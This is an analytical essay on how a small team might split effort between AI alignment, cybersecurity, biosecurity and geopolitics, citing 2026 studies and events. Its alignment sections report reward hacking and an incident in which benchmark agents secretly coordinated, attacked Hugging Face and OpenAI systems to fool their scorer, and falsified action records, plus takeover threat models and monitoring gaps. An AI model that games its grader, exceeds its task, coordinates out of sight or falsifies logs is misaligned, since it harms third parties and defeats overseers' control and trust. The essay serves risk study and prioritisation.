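Companies now train models on large numbers of tasks that a program scores automatically. The model tries each task many times, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the program cannot distinguish a real solution from a trick, training reinforces the trick. Researchers call such tricks reward hacking. Developers can penalise only the cheating they detect, and the rest still earns full marks, so some models learn to cheat in less obvious ways.

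Christiano worries about what a much more capable model would do with this habit. When a task is hard enough, the surest way to get a high score is to control the grading. To keep that control, the model must avoid getting caught, and the surest way to do that may be to compromise the company's security, then its later models, and eventually anyone who could intervene. thezvi finds the first steps plausible but lists several ways the sequence could stop. The system might stop once it has its reward, or hold back because of the risks, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage.

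Researchers disagree about how far a habit of cheating spreads. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) compares two experiments. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it became broadly malicious, for example recommending theft as a way to make money. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. It cheated on graded tasks but, like the ordinary model, refused to help a user with a terrorist plot. It complied only when the researchers told it that the request was a graded task and made the grader visible.

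The Anthropic result is partly reassuring, because it suggests that a developer could remove much of the problem by fixing the tasks. But it also means that a model's good behaviour in conversation is poor evidence of how it will act when working for a score.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on a benchmark of hacking tasks. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. The fullest public accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research.

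The incident began with tasks that the agents could not solve. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and found that elaborate cheating had become more common during the run and that training had reinforced it.

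Early reports got the agents' motive partly wrong. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that they were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR found that the agents had quickly worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but mistakenly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to deceive the scorer. This motive is more worrying because an agent that is trying to control how its work is judged has a reason to keep acquiring access even after it has the right answer.

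The transcripts are good evidence that training can produce agents that knowingly go beyond their instructions. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, then joined it anyway. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. At least 7% of the transcripts METR examined contain false entries, though all the false entries it found were small, obvious tests.

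There is much weaker evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own, such as gaining power over people. In his summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Some agents found the message board, judged the attack unethical and left. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. Christiano thinks the incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

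Ajeya Cotra, who had argued in 2025 for moving some generalists from AI to biosecurity, was one of METR's investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) gave her personal view that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that operation could then recruit later models. A commenter preferred the simpler explanation that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. That may well be right, but it is only slightly reassuring, because Christiano's scenario also starts with a system trying very hard to complete a task.

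A director should count the Hugging Face intrusion only partly in favour of alignment. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded it was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Better isolation would have stopped these agents whatever their goals. The case for working on alignment is that isolating agents becomes harder as they get better at hacking.

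### Scarce researchers and wider benefits

Security firms already employ people who can defend a hospital network, and universities train virologists regardless of concern about catastrophe. Alignment has no comparable profession to draw on, only the 600 or so technical researchers McAleese counted and any he missed. This argument is weaker than it used to be, because training programmes are producing many more beginners and OpenAI moved existing staff to security, safety and alignment after the incident. Leaders in the field also lean against devoting more effort to misalignment. But there are still few people who can judge whether a method will work on a system more capable than its overseers.

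Alignment work could help in the other areas. An AI system that reliably did what people asked could look for software flaws, design vaccines and help verify a treaty, and might take over much of the alignment research. METR's investigators saw how much this reliability matters when they had six days to read over a thousand very long transcripts and gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made errors that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was assessing. Agents running on the same model had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but could not rule this out.

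Alignment work may not benefit the other areas, because a system that faithfully follows instructions may also be more useful to someone planning an attack.

### Work that AI companies may fund anyway

A company that sells agents has commercial reasons to make them obey. After the July incident, OpenAI began training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards high scores, on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI reported that this work was costly and delayed its research. If companies will accept that expense and delay, an outside team of 20 adds less.

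The delay also supports the opposite view, because alignment may need more work than companies are doing. OpenAI had money, staff and a strong incentive, but in late August it was still gathering evidence that its models were aligned enough for the largest run to go ahead. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists open problems that its researchers consider important, including how to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to pursue many of them.

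Companies also have the strongest incentive to fix the failures that customers notice. A model that behaves well until it is capable enough to escape control would cause no complaints before then. An outside team can study such failures and publish findings that a company might prefer to keep quiet, but the team usually has less access to the most advanced models. METR could investigate the July incident only because OpenAI invited it in, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

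The objection therefore applies strongly to work that companies already do, such as repairing flawed training tasks, but much less to independent investigations and to research that would be useful only if present methods fail. The Alignment Research Center does research of this last kind. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano puts the centre's chance of success nearer 10% than 50%.

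### Doubts that anyone can solve alignment

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that people have no single, stable set of values to align a system with. It adds that even with an agreed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation, and that groups of systems could still do great harm even if each one met its target.

The second claim draws partly on mathematics. For sufficiently expressive systems, whether a system satisfies an alignment property on every possible input is undecidable, so no procedure can always answer correctly. Großmann adds that rare failures matter at scale, since a system that fails once in a million actions will fail about a thousand times in a billion. For the third claim, Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues on models trained to follow Claude's constitution, a document of ethical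 principles. Organisations of several agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria.

These arguments are good reasons not to wait for a perfect solution before doing anything else. They are less useful for dividing a team, because the director's formula doesn't depend on a guarantee of safety. Work that cuts the chance of a takeover from 10% to 8% is extremely valuable even if nobody can ever prove a system safe. The undecidability results concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that people can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. Preventing a takeover might only require solving a fairly narrow problem, such as making agents stay within their permissions and stop when told to, which people can work on without first settling what humanity values.

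Großmann also calls alignment an important form of risk control and says that much of the research gives useful insight into how models fail. But Großmann recommends investing now in mitigating harm and making institutions more resilient, which is an argument for putting some of the team on other areas. The point about groups matters more for what alignment researchers should study, since the July incident involved hundreds of cooperating agents.

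A director who still suspects that alignment may be impossible can lower its weight to reflect that doubt. If the illustrative weight of 10 assumed that a solution exists, and the director thinks there is only a 70% chance that one does, the weight falls to 7.

### Methods that nobody uses

OpenAI already had several defences that could have limited the July incident. It had not applied its customer safeguards to its internal tests. When it later measured a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same tasks, the standard ChatGPT setup reduced that tendency by a factor of more than 100. If OpenAI's current system for monitoring models' reasoning had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in July did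 not know about it.

On this evidence, another alignment method might have made little difference, but research can also affect whether companies use the methods that exist. A cheap method that doesn't slow a model down is easier to adopt, and a clear demonstration of danger gives managers a reason to pay for an expensive one. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

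That reply holds for a company that has just had a serious incident, but less well for a competitor that hasn't or a government that believes a rival is ahead. Christiano spent his third lecture on transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, and he thinks companies should probably slow down now while they improve security and governance. His estimate of the danger therefore supports work on geopolitics and cybersecurity as well as alignment.

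Whether it is more valuable to look for a reliable alignment method or to get companies to use one depends on which is less likely to happen. Suppose there is a 20% chance that researchers find a reliable method in time and a 50% chance that companies would use it, so the chance of both is 10%. Raising the first probability by ten percentage points brings the chance of both to 15%, while raising the second by ten brings it only to 12%. If a good method were likely and its use doubtful, raising the second probability would help more.

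### When more than half the team belongs on alignment

Suppose the director of the illustrative team puts ten people on alignment and divides the other ten as well as possible, with five in biosecurity and five in geopolitics. An extra researcher in any of the other three areas is then worth 0.2. For alignment to deserve an eleventh person, its marginal value must still be above 0.2 with ten already there, which requires

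w > 0.2 × (outside effort + 10)

With 60 outsiders, alignment's weight has to exceed 14 instead of the illustrative 10. If companies doubled the outside effort to 120, the weight would have to exceed 26. If a third of the present outsiders make products more convenient but do nothing to prevent a takeover, only 40 count, and any weight above 10 is enough. The director can learn a lot about how many outsiders count by finding out what people at the companies work on.

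A weight of 14 is 4.7 times the illustrative weight of biosecurity. At the midpoints of her ranges, Cotra's 2025 estimates put existential risk from AI at about 12 times that from biology, so alignment would pass this test even if research on it were only half as tractable as biosecurity research. The test is harder to pass against geopolitics, because the director would have to believe that the risk of losing control of AI, adjusted for tractability, is almost three times the combined risk from war, arms races and AI-enabled human takeover.

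These thresholds assume 20 people who could work equally well in any area. If all 20 are alignment specialists who would be 30% as productive elsewhere, an illustrative weight slightly above 5 is enough to keep more than half of them on alignment.

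## The case for cybersecurity and biosecurity

The case for alignment depends on AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended. Cyber-attacks and pandemics can be catastrophic without that. A criminal gang can use a model that follows its instructions to break into hospital networks, and a virus can jump from an animal to a person without any AI involved. A director who thinks an AI takeover is unlikely, or that nobody can do much to prevent one, may still want a large part of the team to work on these two areas.

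Defences in both areas also tend to work whoever the attacker is. Patching a hospital's software makes it harder for a teenager, a foreign intelligence service or a runaway AI agent to break in. A respirator filters out an engineered virus as well as a natural one. The director therefore doesn't need to know which danger will arrive first.

Progress in cybersecurity and biosecurity is easier to check than progress in alignment. A security team can pay skilled hackers to attack its network, repair the flaws they find and have them try again. An engineer can count the particles that get through a filter. Alignment researchers can't run an equally direct test on a system more capable than themselves, since it might behave well only while they are watching. But this advantage is smaller for the worst attacks. A hostile state may still breach a network that withstands hired hackers, and nobody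 can stage a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity to test the defenses against it.

### Underinvestment in rare disasters

Societies also spend too little on preparing for rare disasters. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for criticising predictions that AI will wipe out humanity, made this argument in October 2026, using pandemics as their main example. In a 2019 report, published shortly before COVID-19, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The panel estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the root cause is that voters reward spending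 on relief but not on preparedness.

They consider cybersecurity even less prepared. Companies bear the losses from everyday hacking, so they have a reason to limit them. But no company would bear the full cost of an attack that took down much of the internet, so none pays enough to prevent one. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, does not cover severe state-backed attacks. Security specialists also have no tradition of modelling catastrophes, unlike people who study pandemics or financial crises.

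Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of what effective altruists have argued about neglected risks, including the use of expected losses to show how unprepared societies are, but they disagree about the remedy. They think AI amplifies existing weaknesses, and that it is a mistake to treat its effect on biological risk as an alignment problem. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* made resilience, the ability to withstand disasters and recover from them, their main approach to catastrophic risk. Later, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they present resilience as a less restrictive alternative to limits on what AI companies may release. Such limits burden the companies and the public rather than the people who would do the harm.

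*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in the Breakthrough Journal, also argues that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit, and that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. It was written by two veterans of arguments over climate change and nuclear power who claim no expertise in AI.

There is strong evidence that governments underinvest in pandemic preparedness, and someone who expects an AI takeover can accept all of it. Giving alignment a low priority requires further assumptions, such as that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both, and also rejects setting risks aside by labeling them "speculative". If the AI Futures Project is right, patched software and stockpiled respirators might slow a hostile AI system but probably wouldn't stop it. The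 resilience argument is therefore a good reason for a director to raise the weights on cybersecurity and biosecurity, but not to lower the weight on alignment.

### Security problems that few people work on

Cybersecurity is a huge field, so the case for adding people from a small team depends on finding neglected problems. Abbey Chaver looked for them for Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, in an investigation that Chaver describes as relatively shallow. Chaver recommends a shortlist of five problems, all concerned with who can use powerful AI systems and what those systems can do without permission.

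One cybersecurity problem is protecting model weights from theft. The most ambitious target is SL5, a security standard meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. AI companies employ security staff, but Chaver finds that they focus on urgent, short-term needs. Customers also want much less protection than SL5 would give, so a start-up selling SL5 security may struggle to find buyers.

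Another is authorisation, which means checking who is asking before a model helps with dangerous work. It includes identity checks, licences for certain uses, and hardware that makes a stolen model hard to run at scale. Anthropic already has a simple version. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), the company reroutes most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 to an older model, and plans to give verified security professionals broader access. Biology organisations whose work the safeguards obstruct can apply to a separate programme. But these schemes cover only one company's customers, so they don't address stolen weights or models that anyone can download. Authorisation is probably neglected because a company gains little from research into turning customers away.

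The shortlist also includes verifying computation, which would let an outsider confirm what a data centre is training or running. Few customers need this today. It would mainly be used to enforce rules or agreements that mostly don't exist yet, and until they do, researchers will have to rely on grants and governments for funding.

The other two problems are how to use AI workers that nobody fully trusts, and how to prevent, detect and respond to rogue deployments, in which AI systems run outside their developers' control. Chaver thinks people outside the AI safety community are very unlikely to work on these, partly because policymakers don't yet take them seriously. The Hugging Face incident has probably changed that somewhat, at least inside OpenAI.

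Chaver estimated how many people contribute to each kind of work, here grouped under short descriptions:

| Work | Estimated contributors |
| --- | --- |
| Protecting weights and algorithms from theft | 30–40 |
| Guarding training data and models against sabotage | 30–50 |
| Authorisation, including locks on stolen models | 2–10 |
| Verifying what data centres compute | 20–30 |
| Permissions and monitoring for AI workers | 5–15 |
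| Detecting and stopping rogue deployments | 1–5 |
| Securing critical infrastructure | 150–200 |
| Securing code written by AI | 120–150 |

The last two rows are not on the shortlist. Chaver considers critical infrastructure important but relatively well supplied with money, people and attention. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have worked on the shortlist problems in a way that bears on existential risk, many of them part-time, which amounts to 40 to 60 FTEs. That is roughly two to three times the 21 FTEs that McAleese listed under AI security. Both counts are rough, and Chaver's probably leaves out research that companies keep private.

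Suppose that counting only these people cuts the illustrative outside effort in cybersecurity from 10 people to 5. The team's best split then changes from 0/2/8/10 to about 0/6/6.5/7.5, which gives cybersecurity four more people. But the shortlist doesn't cover every way a cyber-attack could cause a catastrophe, so a director who counts only these people must also count only the risk that the shortlist covers. If that is half the risk, the shortlist's weight is 1 instead of 2, and it gets about one person.

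Chaver also argues that researchers have already developed many of the techniques for security work, that the problems are well defined, and that the results should remain useful if AI systems stop resembling today's language models. The work matters most if AI becomes dangerous before anyone has solved alignment. But a superintelligent system might evade any protection, and an attacker can sometimes persuade an employee to give them access. Stronger security could also help whoever controls the AI to concentrate power, or tempt a rival to strike first. Chaver considers these objections reasonable and does not claim to have refuted them.

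### AI attacks on a simulated network

The size of the cyber threat depends partly on what AI systems can do without a skilled human. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of a whole company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

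A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the improvement is probably real, because the newer version also completed a range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither the earlier version nor any other model had ever completed that range.

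These networks are easier to attack than most important networks. They have no staff watching for intruders and lack defensive software that real companies often have, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alert. The attacker also starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests may also understate what the models can do, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and performance was still improving at that limit.

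AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The longest tasks are now too easy to measure the best models properly, and only six take an expert eight hours or more.

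Sceptics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a good argument against treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it does not reduce the threat, because it means two companies had models with these abilities. Anthropic has since released stronger models, although its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no indication that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities.

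The cyber ranges are better evidence about neglected small organisations than about power grids or AI companies. A hospital or local water supplier with an old network and no security staff looks quite like AISI's simulation. It mostly needs ordinary measures such as security updates, good access controls and someone to read the logs.

### Biological defences that work against any attacker

Biosecurity also has defences, such as early detection, that work regardless of who released a pathogen or whether anyone did. Many disease tests look for a particular known virus and miss a new one, but sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater samples can reveal something unfamiliar that is becoming more common. Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, noticing an outbreak 12 days sooner means that only an eighth as many people have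 caught the disease by then.

Protective equipment requires even less information about the virus, because a respirator traps particles based on their size and movement, whatever virus they carry. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters suit a stockpile, since one can protect a nurse or power-station worker for months. Respirators only help if people have them when the outbreak starts and wear them properly.

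Air cleaning works without anyone changing their behaviour. The amount of virus in a room levels off when the room loses it as fast as an infected person breathes it out. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, and filters or germicidal ultraviolet lamps add the equivalent of eight more air changes an hour, the amount falls to about a fifth of what it would be with ventilation alone. Air cleaning gives less protection to two people talking face to face, and none against diseases that spread through food or water.

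To develop a vaccine or drug, researchers usually need to identify the pathogen, but not the attacker. With some newer vaccine technologies, manufacturers can replace the genetic sequence and keep most of the process. Scientists designed the first COVID-19 vaccines of this kind within days of seeing the virus's genome, but regulators authorised them only about 11 months later. Testing and production took most of that time, so research on faster trials or spare manufacturing capacity might save more lives than research on faster design.

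These measures are also more effective in combination. If each infected person would normally infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once people prevent more than two-thirds of those infections. Respirators that halved transmission and air cleaning that halved it again would bring the number from 3 to 0.75, while either one alone would bring it only to 1.5, and the outbreak would keep growing.

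### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

Some of the concern about biology is that AI could give unskilled people abilities that only trained scientists used to have. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

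The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further through the intermediate steps, but no task showed a statistically significant difference when the researchers counted everyone who had started.

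Hong and colleagues then pooled the results in a statistical model that they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no effect. Under the model, there is an 86% probability that AI helps at least a little, but it is unlikely to raise the chance of success more than 2.6-fold.

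So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials or join the steps into one project, so the results are a poor guide to a real attack. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does.

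A director can use the interval to see how much this uncertainty changes the split. Suppose, as an illustration, that a third of the risk behind biosecurity's weight of 3 comes from attackers held back by a lack of skill, and that AI multiplies that third by the trial's estimate. The weight rises to 3.4, and the best split puts about 10 of the 20 people in biosecurity instead of 8. Biosecurity gets about 14 people at the top of the interval, where its weight is 4.6, and about 7 at the bottom. These figures apply to mid-2025 models and leave out trained scientists, who can more easily spot a wrong answer.

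### Anthropic's biological thresholds

Anthropic's judgements cover newer models but rely on the company's own tests instead of a trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

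On 1 September 2026, Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later it concluded the same about Opus 5.5, which still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic (2026) treats even Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, as having reached CB-1.

This is consistent with the trial. Hong and colleagues measured whether beginners finished laboratory work with help from models that were more than a year old by September 2026. Anthropic judges whether its newest models could provide meaningful help, which a model can do without enabling a beginner to finish. If a company can't rule out that a model has crossed a safety threshold, it also has reason to assume that the model has. A director would learn much more from a trial like Hong's with 2026 models than from either source.

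In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* described the judgement on CB-2 as much less clear than for previous models, and warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had also reworded the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new version requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, so staying below it is somewhat less reassuring than it would have been under the old wording.

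*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it objects that the conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic reported no independent check. One automated test may also have underestimated the model, because the humans in the comparison had an estimated 2 to 10 times as many resources. An outside team could check the conclusion independently, but only if Anthropic gave it access.

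### Large industries and health agencies

The obvious objection to both areas is that so many people already work on them that five more researchers would hardly be noticeable. Security companies, national cyber agencies, public health bodies and vaccine manufacturers employ far more people than AI safety does. Anthropic alone launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview.

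This is a strong objection to general work, such as defending ordinary companies or studying seasonal flu. It is weaker where outsiders have no reason to prepare for the worst case. An insurer that excludes state-backed attacks has less reason to fund research on them, and a health agency under pressure to find hospital beds this winter may put off air-cleaning trials. The very small numbers in Chaver's estimates also support this, at least for authorisation and rogue deployments.

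A director has no equally detailed count of outside researchers for biosecurity, and the best split depends heavily on the number they assume. Raising the illustrative figure from 10 people to 20 changes the best split from 0/2/8/10 to about 5/3/0/12, so biosecurity loses all eight of its researchers. Before hiring, a director should therefore list the groups working on a specific project, such as respirators for essential workers, instead of estimating the size of the whole field.

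### Knowledge that helps attackers

Defensive research can also produce knowledge that attackers can use. A tool that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it first, and a study of how a virus evades immunity could help someone make it more dangerous. AI companies face the same problem when they decide what a model may discuss. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests, but continued to bar work, such as virology and toxicology, that could aid either defense or attack. Anthropic acknowledges that the broader safeguards on its strongest models also limit useful biology research.

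In software, openness often favours defenders, because a published fix can protect everyone who installs it. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code at every access level. Naam (2026) goes further in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, arguing that broad access to AI is the best way to help people secure their own sites. That conflicts with Chaver's interest in authorisation. Naam's argument is more convincing for organisations that can install fixes quickly than for hospitals whose equipment nobody has updated in years. He says he would reconsider if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk.

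In biology the balance is different, because there is no equivalent of a software update that can be sent to the whole population. A small team can avoid much of the problem by choosing projects that tell an attacker almost nothing useful, such as better respirators, air filters and plans for spare vaccine production. Research that creates or studies more dangerous pathogens needs specialist oversight, and a team without that oversight should not do it.

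### Whether research is what is missing

If governments ignored most of what 11 panels recommended, as the evidence for underinvestment suggests, another report may achieve very little. Hospitals already know that they should update their software, but they often lack the money and staff to do it. Stockpiling respirators requires a buyer and a warehouse more than it requires more research.

Chaver finds a similar gap in AI security. A policy group such as RAND, an American research institute, identifies an objective and proposes ways to reach it. A technical organisation then has to turn the proposal into something usable, and companies or regulators have to adopt it. The policy groups are the most mature part of this chain. Many of the proposals have no organisation outside the AI companies that could build them.

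Companies and governments have sometimes adopted good research. RAND's report on securing model weights became a voluntary industry standard, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to it in their safety policies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another research group, first publicly promoted verifying where AI chips are. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan later included the idea, and Nvidia developed it as a feature. In both cases a fairly small group wrote something that a much larger organisation could use, so Chaver still regards this kind of research as highly valuable.

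These successes are not typical, since proposals that nobody adopted attract less attention, but they do suggest how a director should staff the two areas. According to Chaver, the scarcest people are experienced security engineers, specialists in AI hardware and infrastructure, people who can write standards, and people who can start and lead organisations. In biosecurity, the equivalent might be someone who has run a procurement programme or taken a medical device through regulation. If the team of 20 has nobody like that, the next hire in either area should probably be one of these people, even if it means one fewer researcher.

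## The case for geopolitics

Rivalry limits how much time and money companies and governments spend on safety. A company that spends three more months testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government that requires the extra testing may worry about falling behind another state.

Alignment also doesn't settle whom an AI system obeys, so an aligned system could serve a general planning a coup as well as it serves a hospital. People who want more of the team on geopolitics add that few researchers understand both AI hardware and diplomacy, so each additional one could make an unusually large difference.

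### Rivalry and the time for safety work

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" automated AI research. That August, a report from the Institute for Progress, an American innovation policy think tank, explained why the companies might need a government's help. Each developer adds to a shared danger but gains money or power by pushing ahead while the others hold back, so each has a reason to promise caution and then not practise it.

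A lead over competitors gives a cautious developer time to work on safety before they catch up. The Institute for Progress puts the American lead over China at about eight months, so a six-month American pause for safety work would use up three quarters of it. The computing power needed to train a given model may also be falling at least tenfold a year. A training run that needs 1,000 units of computing today would then need 10 or fewer in two years, when many more developers could afford it. Even with a lead, an agreement would eventually have to cover those developers too.

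Companies sometimes slow down on their own, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. But that delay followed a public failure, so it is weak evidence that a company would slow down because of a danger it only suspected.

### A role-playing game about the race

Some older evidence about races comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which people play the leaders of states and technology companies competing to build AI that would transform the world. Teams gather researchers, computing power and data, and they can negotiate, spy on one another or use military force. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. A specialist in eliciting judgements questioned the three senior facilitators, whose answers yielded twelve recurring patterns.

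Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events in the games. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. American companies usually sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China, and the losing bloc often used force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Teams usually agreed to slow down only after a government stepped in, and even then deception was common. Good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate. The facilitators came to believe that states with opposing ideologies would often have to guarantee each other's autonomy before they could coordinate, and that too few people study how to write such an agreement.

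This is weak evidence about how real states would behave. The designers built the race into the game and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so the races and catastrophes are unsurprising. The average game took less than five hours, and a player who started a war over Taiwan lost nothing by it and had no generals or finance ministry to persuade. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch between portraying a Democratic president and a Republican one, so portrayals of the Chinese leadership are hard to trust. The twelve patterns also come from three people's memories, and they may have remembered the dramatic games best.

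The game is more useful for finding problems that a real agreement would have to solve, such as stolen weights and cheating, than for estimating the chance of a war.

### Preventing wars and races

One kind of geopolitics research tries to stop accidents and misunderstandings from becoming conflicts and to give rivals less reason to hurry. The United States and China created an opening for this work on 25 September 2026, when they announced talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. In the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese version just calls the technology AI. A bigger problem is that the White House set no starting date for the channel. It also left open which incidents would trigger a message and what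 each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

A researcher could help fill those gaps. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. The researcher could list past incidents and show which ones each proposed threshold would have caught, to help the governments avoid setting it so low that it produces too many warnings or so high that warnings come too late. Triolo adds that both countries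 first need rules requiring their own companies to report incidents, and technical staff to run the channel.

Progress since September has been modest. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen three days later, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards but hadn't gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit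 ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

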